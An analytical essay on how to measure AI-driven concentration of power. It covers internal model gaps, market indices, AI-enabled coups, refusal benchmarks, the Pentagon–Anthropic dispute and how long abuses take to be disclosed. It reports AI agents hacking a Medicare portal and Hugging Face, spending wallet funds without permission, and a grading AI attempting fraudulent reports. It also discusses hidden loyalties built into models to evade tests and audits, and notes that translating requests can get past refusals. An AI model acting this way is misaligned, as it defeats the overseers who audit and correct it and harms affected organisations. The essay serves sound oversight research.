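These lags all measure how far open models trail closed models that the public can use. Companies also have models that they use internally before release or never release. The gap between these and the best public model is the most direct measure of exclusive access, but also the one with the worst data. For example, Epoch's table of models lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and gives no score for it. No company regularly publishes figures for this gap that outsiders could check.

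The time a developer spends using a model before releasing it adds directly to the lag. For example, if Anthropic had been using Claude Fable 5.1, the model whose score Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, for 60 days before releasing it, Kimi would have been 153 days behind the first model to reach its level, rather than 93.

There is some evidence that the gap matters. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports fears among staff at both companies that some internal models are too dangerous to release. If the companies act on those fears, they will keep their most capable systems to themselves. This indicator would then give the same reading whether a company withheld models for safety or to hoard power.

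*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes a rule that would limit the gap between developers' internal and public models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested that developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require them to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way. The rule would give analysts dated releases to count, but it would also give more people access to any dangerous abilities the models have.

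Without such a rule, companies could still publish four dates for each model: when training ended, when staff began using it, when outside evaluators first had access and when the public did. They could also report what staff used the model for before its public release, since six months of safety tests would be much less worrying than six months of using it to design its successor or advise one political party.

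### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim and colleagues proposed an AI Power Disparity Index that goes beyond resources by treating power as a relationship between two actors. A has power over B to the extent that A's wishes change what B does. The proposal starts with four groups: technology companies, governments, academia, and civil society (including the general public).

For each pair, the index would describe six things, mostly taken from the political scientist Robert Dahl:

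- the bases of A's power, such as money, data, chips or legal authority;
- the means by which A can use them, such as passing a law or withdrawing funding;
- the scope, meaning which of B's actions A can affect;
- the degree, meaning how much A can change the probability of each action;
- what it costs A to exert influence;
- what it costs B to comply or refuse.

Suppose a company threatens to move its data centres abroad unless a government drops a planned safety rule. The data centres are the base, the threat is the means, and the government's decision about the rule is within the scope. If the threat raises the chance of this concession from 20% to 50%, the degree is 30 percentage points. A list of chip owners would record only the data centres.

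The paper gives examples of what analysts might count, but few exact measures. One example is the number of press releases an organisation issues, as a sign of its ability to influence the political agenda. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a poor guide to which issues the media emphasise.

An expert panel would choose the indicators using the Delphi method. Organisers would recruit people from all four groups and then add members to correct any imbalance. The panel would begin with an open discussion of whether the index makes sense. In later rounds, members would answer questions about actors, indicators and data sources, see a summary of everyone's views and revise their own, until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity is meant to keep prominent members from dominating, which matters because the panel would be assessing power and some members would have much more of it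 than others.

The paper completes only the framework, the first of ten steps in the standard handbook for building such indices. Later steps include collecting data, choosing weights and testing how much the results depend on those choices.

The index would take a lot of work to compile. Four groups have 12 relationships, since A's power over B differs from B's power over A, and scoring each one on six dimensions requires at least 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index could split the technology sector into ten actors, which would raise the total to 936 entries, most of them matters of judgement.

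Detecting extreme power concentration requires splitting some of the groups. If a president took control of the army's AI systems from the legislature, power would move within the "government" group, and the four-group version would show no change. It also would not show one company overtaking all the others.

### From market share to power

A dominant supplier has power over its customers if they cannot buy elsewhere, it can afford to refuse them, and nobody can overrule it. Nvidia doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

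Nvidia's customers have some alternatives. About three-quarters of Google's computing capacity runs on chips Google designed itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share in China has fallen below 60% as the government has pushed data centres to buy domestic chips. Chinese data-centre chips remain years behind, however. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because an efficient firm wins customers, so the index alone cannot show whether competition has weakened. Nvidia's customers may buy its chips because they are better, and may switch if that changes. The warning applies less to inputs such as advanced packaging or gallium, which have few substitutes.

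Nvidia also depends on its buyers. Its five largest customers provide slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, so refusing to supply them would damage Nvidia too. Governments also overrule it. Nvidia could not sell its H200 chip to China until the US government gave permission in December 2025, and Chinese companies were not allowed to order it until several months later. Weber defines power as the ability to get one's way against resistance. By that definition, Nvidia had less power over these sales than either government, despite its 6,889 points on the index.

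Competition among models is stronger still. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Customers who can switch to an open model are hard to exploit, but they still need chips to run it, as with a leaked model.

The same statistics can also understate how concentrated power is. Counted separately, the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle contribute about 1,150 points to the index of computing capacity. If the US government could direct all five, they would count as one actor with a 71% share and contribute 5,041 points. An emergency law that let a president commandeer data centres could therefore more than quadruple their contribution overnight, even if no chips changed owners.

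How close the United States is to the higher figure depends on whether courts and legislators would block such an order, and whether the companies would obey it. Market data don't measure either of these, so an analyst would also need measures of the checks on the executive.

### What change would count as a warning

An index above 1,800 is not a useful warning sign of power concentration. That threshold was designed for reviewing mergers, and seven of the nine markets in Akimitsu's main comparison already exceed it, so the warning would be constant whether or not anyone was close to taking over a society. Growth in the whole industry's sales is no more useful, because an industry can grow without power becoming more concentrated.

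A change in who can get access would be more informative. One warning sign would be if a single developer's share of the computing capacity in the table of users rose from under 30% to over half while its rivals tried and failed to obtain more. A change that large would exceed the uncertainty in the estimates. Another warning sign would be a widening gap in ability between a company's internal and public models, combined with evidence that the company was using the internal models for its own advantage and refusing access even to trusted outsiders. A third would be a law, merger or secret agreement that put several supposedly independent suppliers under one person's command.

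These thresholds are judgements. Requiring all three changes at once would prevent many false alarms but could miss a real seizure of power, much as waiting for both red zones for credit would have missed most banking crises. For example, a president who commandeered several companies' data centres would not need any one developer to be ahead, and a company with a far better secret model might not need half the chips.

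A reasonable compromise would be to investigate when any one of these changes occurs, and to take costly measures only when two occur together. Investigators would need to find out who can use the best systems, who can cut off other people's access, and who could order that access cut off.

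## Measuring how far rulers and owners still depend on other people

The best AI would be of limited use to an aspiring dictator who still needed thousands of people to carry out illegal orders. Company owners also need staff, who can strike, resign or talk to journalists. According to the human-cooperation argument, this need for other people has always limited power, and AI could remove the need. If so, observers might see rulers and owners becoming less dependent on people before anyone misuses the freedom this gives them.

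### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the argument to deliberate seizures of power. They worry about exclusive access to the best models and about whom AI systems obey. In one of their scenarios, an army that fears war hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

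AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation could then pass it on, until one controls military equipment. The army's tests might come too late, because the systems would already be trying to pass them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. They compare the result to a rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income and so has less reason to listen to taxpayers. People might even grow richer as they lose influence, so rising living standards would not prove that they are safe.

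No single indicator is likely to cover both coups and gradual disempowerment. A coup might need only a few automated army units, which would never show up in national statistics. Gradual disempowerment should show up there, but an investigator looking for conspirators would find none.

### Four premises

Both versions share three premises with the earlier argument that AI could make concentrated power last: rulers have been restrained by their need for people who could refuse, AI will be able to do those people's work, and AI systems will restrain those in charge less than human staff did. Both versions also assume that governments and companies will use AI for that work, including in armies and police forces.

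Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that states had reason to build schools and extend political rights when they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. But Stalin also needed workers and soldiers, and he kept most of them obedient through fear. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades yet remains a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. Dependence on people therefore seems to be one restraint on rulers among several, and a country could lose it without losing its freedom.

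Forethought is writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and about robots that can replace soldiers. It accepted in 2025 that this was far beyond existing systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. That assumption has held up well so far for research and office work, but the case for robots is weaker. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but a low running cost would not make a robot able to do a soldier's job.

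Institutions may also decline to use AI that could replace their staff. Armies are cautious about adopting new technology, and legislators can require a human judge or police officer. Forethought replies that competition between armies could overcome this caution, and that a coup would not need a fully automated army. The objection that institutions may hold back is stronger against gradual disempowerment, which requires automation across most of the economy and government. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries that limit automation may fall behind those that don't.

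The most uncertain premise is that AI systems will restrain those in charge less than people did. Forethought expects strong pressure for military and government AI to obey the law, and doesn't expect blind loyalty by default. If engineers could make systems reliably refuse illegal orders, an automated army might be a better safeguard than a human one, since soldiers have often fired on crowds. But it is hard to decide what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. By Forethought's own assessment, it was also hard in 2025 to insert hidden loyalties into a major model unnoticed. Detection may improve, but that may not help if outside auditors have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models.

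### What anyone can observe

Each premise suggests something to measure, but the quantities closest to the danger are the hardest to observe.

| Quantity | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Military, police and administrative work that no longer needs a person who could refuse | Apparently unmeasured, and the details of military systems are often secret |
| Share of research tasks that AI agents complete alone at AI companies | Public when a company chooses to publish it |
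| Labour's share of income, and government revenue from taxes on wages | Public |
| Who can change the instructions of government AI systems | Mostly secret |
| Hidden loyalties in AI systems | Unmeasured |
| How often AI models refuse to help someone gain power | Public for released models, secret for internal ones |

### Soldiers, police and officials

There seems to be no published estimate of how much military, police or administrative work AI can do without relying on people who could refuse to do it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how AI is taking on more military work. Defence contractors sell software that assigns tasks to drones and suggests to soldiers how to find and attack targets. The Pentagon is building a command system that uses AI to analyse information from all its forces and speed up commanders'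 decisions. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to measure the project's progress. If the Pentagon still lacked such a framework, outsiders probably can't work out how many human decisions the system has replaced.

Inspections would be difficult even with a government's consent. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable test exists for AI. An inspector could count a country's drones, but two identical drones might run different software, so that only one needs a person's approval to fire.

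The percentage of tasks that are automated could also mislead. Suppose that arresting the opposition takes 900 analysts to find people and 100 officers to detain them. If AI replaces all the analysts, 90% of the jobs are automated, but the 100 officers can still refuse. In an army of 100 battalions, by contrast, three fully automated battalions would be only 3% of the force but might be enough for a coup.

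Two other counts would be more informative: the smallest number of people who would have to cooperate to carry out an illegal order, and the largest force that one person could direct without anyone else's agreement. Forethought recommends limiting how much military AI one person can direct, so that nobody can direct enough to stage a coup. Calculating either number would require access to command procedures, which a legislature could demand to see in private even if it never published them.

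Human approval is a weak check if operators have no time to think before giving it. One measure is how often they reject the software's recommendations. A fall in the rejection rate from 5% to 0.1% could mean that operators have stopped checking, or that the software has improved. An auditor could tell which by inserting a few clearly illegal recommendations and counting how many the operators catch.

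### Researchers at AI companies

Staff at AI companies can also refuse to cooperate. A chief executive who wanted to build a hidden loyalty into a model would currently need engineers to do the work, and any of them could report it. Automated research would remove that obstacle, so progress towards it is an early sign of the hidden-loyalty scenario, and one of the few that anyone has measured.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, assesses how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training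 runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Part of the increase may have come from researchers learning what agents are good at and giving them more suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. The company also estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and errors in those estimates would put some tasks in the wrong category.

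Agents that finish half their tasks alone are still far from replacing a research team. If a project had ten steps of two to four hours, and agents had a 46% chance of completing each step regardless of how the others went, they would complete the whole project without help about once in 2,400 attempts. At 79% per step, they would complete it about once in 11 attempts. But one person could fix the failed steps, so the number of people a project needs could fall long before the success rate reaches 100%.

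Spending on agents and the time they run are weaker measures. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on agents, though OpenAI said people were still central to AI development. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. That figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, so an agent that failed all night would still raise it.

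To give early warning, companies would need to report the smallest number of people who could train and release a new model without anyone else examining it. A fall from several hundred to five would be alarming even if all five seemed honest, because so few people would be left to notice if one of them wasn't.

### Wages and taxes

Labour's share of income, the portion of a country's income that goes to people for their work, is the easiest of these indicators to find. It should fall if machines replace workers. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% in the United States and describe it as stable for over a century. A narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits, is roughly half of gross domestic income. Estimates like the 60% usually also include an allowance for self-employed people's work, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean that labour's share has fallen.

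AI is only one possible cause of a fall in labour's share of income. Labour's share of US business income had already dropped by about six percentage points between 2000 and the mid-2010s, before AI could do much office work. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, competition from low-wage countries, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. That drop averaged about 0.4 points a year, so a further drop of two points in five years would be no faster than the old trend. To attribute a fall to AI, an analyst would want evidence that labour's share was falling fastest in the industries that use AI most, and that it was not already falling there before they adopted AI.

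The indicator could also be falsely reassuring. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse only shortly before it is complete. Some of the people whose refusal matters most also earn a tiny part of national income. The 1.3 million active-duty members of the US armed forces make up less than 1% of the country's workers, so AI could replace all of them and barely affect labour's share.

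The share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages is a more direct measure of a government's dependence on workers. Personal income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, but the share from wages is smaller because income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. If taxes on AI companies' profits replaced most of this revenue, the government could lose much of its financial reason to keep people employed and healthy. But the share would also fall if a government cut taxes on wages to help workers, even if the economy needed them as much as before.

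A government that taxed AI profits and gave everyone a generous income would protect living standards, but as Kulveit and colleagues note, citizens would then depend on the state more than it depended on them. A poverty index would improve while people's bargaining power declined. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, but they do not say at what level either would become dangerous.

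### Who can change the instructions

If machines replace people who could refuse orders, much depends on whose orders the machines follow. Analysts could check how many people must approve a change to a system's instructions, whether the law takes priority over a commander's orders, and whether anyone outside the chain of command sees a record of the changes. These rules could appear in contracts and design documents before the first system enters service, so they could give earlier warning than almost any other indicator in the table.

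A warning sign would be a change that let one official rewrite a military AI system's instructions without anyone else's approval, or that placed a president's orders above the law. A rule that the system must obey the president is not a warning sign in itself, since elected leaders command the armed forces in many democracies. Some companies publish the rules their commercial models should follow, but this doesn't show that the models follow them or that a government's version has the same rules.

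Hidden loyalties in an AI system would not appear in any document. Auditors could estimate how often they would detect them by having one team plant such loyalties in test models and another team search for them. Even if the searchers found eight out of ten, a company with much better AI than the auditors could probably hide a loyalty more skilfully than the test team did, so a clean audit would be weak evidence that a system has none.

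### Whether models refuse

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI models refuse to help people gain power. In October, they sent 12 American and 12 Chinese models 576 requests they had written, set in places such as governments, workplaces and markets. In a third of the requests, the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone. In another third, the user wanted someone else to lose power, and in the rest, the user wanted to take someone else's power for themselves. None of these requests involved illegal or harmful methods. Another 192 requests didn't shift power but were of kinds that models often refuse, such as writing dark fiction.

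An AI judge graded each answer. It counted an answer as a refusal only if nothing substantial in it advanced the user's goal, so partial help with a warning counted as help. The judge agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of the 60 answers that people had also graded.

| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power that nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone | 23.6% |
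| Requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two kinds of power-shifting request. They also refused more often when more people stood to lose power, from 14% of attempts to take it from an individual to 41% of attempts to take it from a whole society. Refusal rates across all power-shifting requests ranged from 1% for the most permissive model to 35% for the strictest. Models that often refused these requests also often refused unrelated ones, so a high rate may reflect a general tendency to refuse more than how dangerous the request is.

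When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request. Both American and Chinese models were more willing to help weaken targets from the US and its allies than targets from China and its allies, but the refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points. Average refusal rates varied by at most five points across eight languages. Individual models varied more, each with its own pattern, so a user might get help by translating a request that a model had refused.

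The figures are based on the models' first answers to invented requests, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary test of eight models, reasoning made them refuse less often. A persistent user could probably get more help than the models gave in their first answers. A high refusal rate isn't always desirable, because people can seek power legitimately, as an opposition party does when it tries to defeat a government.

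Refusal by AI models has several weaknesses as a check on would-be dictators. A user refused by one model can try another, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less. According to Forethought, employees of AI companies may have versions with few safeguards, so the people best placed to misuse AI may face the fewest refusals. A company can also use a single update to change how its model responds, whereas a government that wants more obedient soldiers has to replace or intimidate them one by one.

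Copies of the same model may also all make the same decision. In the earlier example of the dictator's army, each of the twenty commanders had a 5% chance of refusing an illegal order, so all twenty obeyed only about 36% of the time. If twenty copies of one AI model replaced them, each with the same 5% chance of refusing, and the copies always responded alike, the order would succeed 95% of the time. Using several models from different suppliers would restore some of the lost protection, unless the suppliers had trained them to respond in the same way.

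### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that supplies AI to a government can also refuse to allow some uses of it. Anthropic tried this with its AI model Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the department to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

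On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Three days later, officials ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that a 2018 law on the security of government purchases allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude.

The government argues that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its information systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position. A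 company that could veto military operations would itself hold a great deal of unaccountable power, because voters can't remove its chief executive as they can a president.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also says he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

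Anthropic also argues that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation of the company. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

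It is unclear whether the dispute is a warning sign of power concentration. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and governments often drop suppliers whose terms they dislike. But designating a supplier a security risk could deter other companies from setting their own limits. The 180-day deadline also implies that the Pentagon expected to manage without Claude within six months. A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if no adequate replacement will accept the government's terms. An analyst could therefore track how many leading AI companies still prohibit particular military uses, and how long the Pentagon would take to replace those that do.

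## Measuring whether abuses of power are still found and corrected

A soldier, engineer or supplier who refuses to cooperate can stop an abuse of power before it happens. If nobody refuses, courts, journalists, auditors, regulators and voters have to find the abuse afterwards and force those responsible to undo it. If they could no longer do this, that would be strong evidence that concentrated power had become entrenched.

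### Elections that decide little

Voters could lose their influence while elections continue. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar thought a country like the United States would probably keep the vote, but small groups within the parties would use biased AI systems run by large technology companies to choose candidates, so only people who approved of those companies would reach the ballot. In the written version, Hadshar adds that if AI progresses very fast, elections may come too rarely to have much influence.

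Turnout, vote counting and changes of government could all look normal even if votes had less effect on decisions than before. One test is to count how many of the changes promised by each election's winner took place. If winners kept 60% of their promises about schools and taxes but only 10% of those about AI companies, the companies might be blocking changes that affect them.

This test would fail in Hadshar's scenario, because candidates who already had the companies' approval would make no such promises. Researchers would also have to compare what candidates offer with what voters want. If most voters wanted stricter limits on AI companies and no serious candidate proposed any for several elections in a row, that would be suspicious. But ordinary politics also produces such gaps, especially on issues that decide few people's votes.

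Government revenue might give an earlier sign. Hadshar suggests that democracies may withstand a large income from one source only up to a point. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. A rise in the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies would be a reason to look more closely, though these examples don't establish what share would be dangerous.

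Elections happen too rarely to show a trend quickly. Abuses of power and serious incidents happen more often, so it may be easier to measure how fast institutions respond to them.

### Timing the response

The disclosure lag is the time from an abuse until the public learns of it, and the correction time is the time from then until the responsible body has corrected it. Both might grow if courts and watchdogs were losing their power.

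The idea that correction times lengthen before power becomes entrenched is an analogy with critical slowing down, not an established warning signal. Nobody appears to have tested it, and the analogy is imperfect because abuses of power are not random disturbances.

Suppose a country's courts and watchdogs correct 20 abuses over four years. The numbers are invented.

| Cases | Days from disclosure to correction | Median |
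|---|---|---|
| First ten | 12, 18, 25, 33, 38, 42, 55, 70, 95, 160 | 40 |
| Last ten | 20, 45, 60, 85, 110, 130, 150, 210, 300, 420 | 120 |

Comparing each of the first ten cases with each of the last ten gives 100 pairs, and the later case took longer in 80 of them. If the cases had come in random order, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but factors unrelated to entrenchment could still explain the difference.

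Better detection can raise the median time it takes to correct an abuse. Suppose a country sets up an audit office halfway through the period being measured, and the office uncovers six of the last ten abuses, which would otherwise have stayed hidden. Those six have been going on for years, so each takes 120 days to undo, while the other four still take 40. The median triples from 40 days to 120, even though the country is now correcting abuses it used to miss.

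The later cases may also be harder. Suppose an unlawful dismissal always takes 40 days to reverse and a corrupt contract involving several ministries always takes 120. If seven of the first ten cases are dismissals and seven of the last ten are contracts, the median again rises from 40 to 120 days, even though neither kind of case takes longer than before.

A change in the reporting rules could have the same effect. For example, courts that used to close a case when they ordered a remedy might start waiting until an inspector confirms that the government has complied. If the inspection takes 80 days, every case is recorded as taking 80 days longer.

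To rule out these explanations, analysts would have to compare similar cases that came to light in the same way and that officials timed under the same rules. If reversing an unlawful dismissal that a newspaper had exposed took three times as long as before, the institutions would probably be getting weaker. With only 20 cases, however, each group might have just three or four.

The median can also understate delays if it leaves out open cases. If the three slowest of the last ten cases were still open, counting only finished cases would give a median of 85 days instead of 120. A government that stopped correcting its worst abuses might even appear to be getting faster. Reporting the share of all disclosed cases that were corrected within a fixed period is safer. In this example, the share corrected within 90 days falls from eight in ten to four in ten. Neither measure includes undiscovered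 abuses.

### How long AI incidents have stayed hidden

In OpenAI's 2026 incidents, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. These were not cases of people seizing power, but the company and the affected organisations still had to notice the problem, tell others and fix it, so the incidents provide some real dates for those steps.

The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages. On 19 June an agent researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address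 meant for security tips from the public.

Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They were working on security fixes by 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email, and the public heard on 24 September.

The agency did not know about the breach for 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and then at least 29 to report it. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious at the delay. The known harm was limited. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information.

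These intervals are public because Australian senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it. A government that controlled its parliament could have refused to release it.

The table also includes three incidents with less complete records. Two are from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, and the third is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI did not notice the break-in for a week, by which time the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI. The law firm Sparke Helmore dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July.

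| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When the public heard | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaches Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days |
| Agent spends money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | Mid-October | About 110 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July | After about a week | 21 July | Under three weeks |
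| AI system that grades other models tries to submit fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October | At most 10 days |

The apparent fall in the disclosure lag, from more than three months in June to ten days or less in October, may only reflect when the list was published. A list from 16 October can include an incident from 6 October only if OpenAI disclosed it within ten days. Any October incident that OpenAI takes months to find will appear only in a later list.

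Better detection also affected the figures. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) describes a broad review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face break-in. Without a search of old records, some of the incidents from May and June might never have been found, and their long lags would be missing from the statistics. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic, which should shorten the lags if it works.

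Even the dates of incidents are uncertain. Forlini dates the earliest of OpenAI's 19 published incidents to January, but Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date one to the previous October, a difference about as long as the entire Medicare lag. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page dates the Medicare breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

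The reporting rules also changed during the year. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, set out a voluntary process that lets any employee flag a suspected case. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will disclose a case within six business days if it is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, can take longer, so another breach like the Medicare one might not have a fixed deadline. The deadlines cannot cover the time before anyone notices an incident. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership, but that would not help if the leaders were hiding something.

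Some incidents can also fall outside legal reporting deadlines. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the takeover did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks without saying anything.

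*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven ways reporting systems can differ, including who submits and receives reports, which incidents count, whether anyone enforces the rules and whether people can report anonymously. A change in any of these could alter the measured lags, so each year's figures would need a note of the rules in force.

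Counting the incidents that outsiders find before the company discloses them would also help. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that researchers found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. If outsiders keep finding undisclosed incidents, the company's own figures are incomplete.

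These cases were all accidents, and OpenAI had some reason to publish them as a warning to others. A chief executive who used an AI system to spy on a regulator would try to hide it.

### Who collects the other indicators

Other signs of entrenchment also depend on somebody being free to collect and publish them.

| Indicator | Who could collect it | How someone could silence them |
|---|---|---|
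| Obedience to court orders | Courts, legal journalists, academics | Replace the judges or close the court records |
| Evaluators' freedom to publish | The evaluators themselves | End their contracts, remove findings or declare the work secret |
| Regulators' powers and staff | Legislatures, national auditors, the regulators | Cut budgets or stop publishing the figures |
| AI-assisted surveillance of critics | Auditors with access to search records, journalists, digital-rights groups | Deny access, impose secrecy orders or intimidate the investigators |
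| Control of information channels | Universities, journalists, competition authorities | Block researchers' accounts, cut funding or limit publication |

### Courts and regulators

The simplest measure of whether a government obeys the courts is the share of court orders it carries out on time, but this share can rise as courts lose their independence. Suppose courts issue 100 orders against a government in one year and it obeys 90. The government then replaces the judges, and the new judges issue only ten minor orders the next year, all of which it obeys. Compliance has risen from 90% to 100% because the courts have stopped challenging the government. Researchers would therefore also have to count how many serious cases the courts hear and how often the government loses.

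AI could make it harder to verify compliance with court orders. Anyone can see whether a banned newspaper has reopened, but if a court orders the police to delete an AI system trained on illegally collected messages, only technical experts with access to police computers can check that no copy remains.

A regulator's legal powers may matter more than its headcount, though headcount is easy to find in many countries. Twenty inspectors who can enter a data centre and copy its records could discover more than 200 inspectors could if they had to ask permission. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, could not legally compel outside organisations to share information about breaches affecting the credentials it issues. The federal auditor recommended giving the agency new powers. In the June case,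 the agency's own systems were breached, but it still learned of the breach only because OpenAI chose to email.

Finding abuses also depends on staffing, because someone has to read such emails. A useful measure would be the number of qualified investigators per open case. Another would be how often politicians remove the head of the regulator or leave the post vacant, since one dismissal can weaken an agency without changing its headcount much.

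### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company could see misuse that courts and regulators would miss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

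OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

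A right to publish doesn't help much if evaluators can't see enough to find anything to report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when making decisions. Contract length also matters, because a company can remove a critical evaluator without vetoing any reports by not renewing its contract. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

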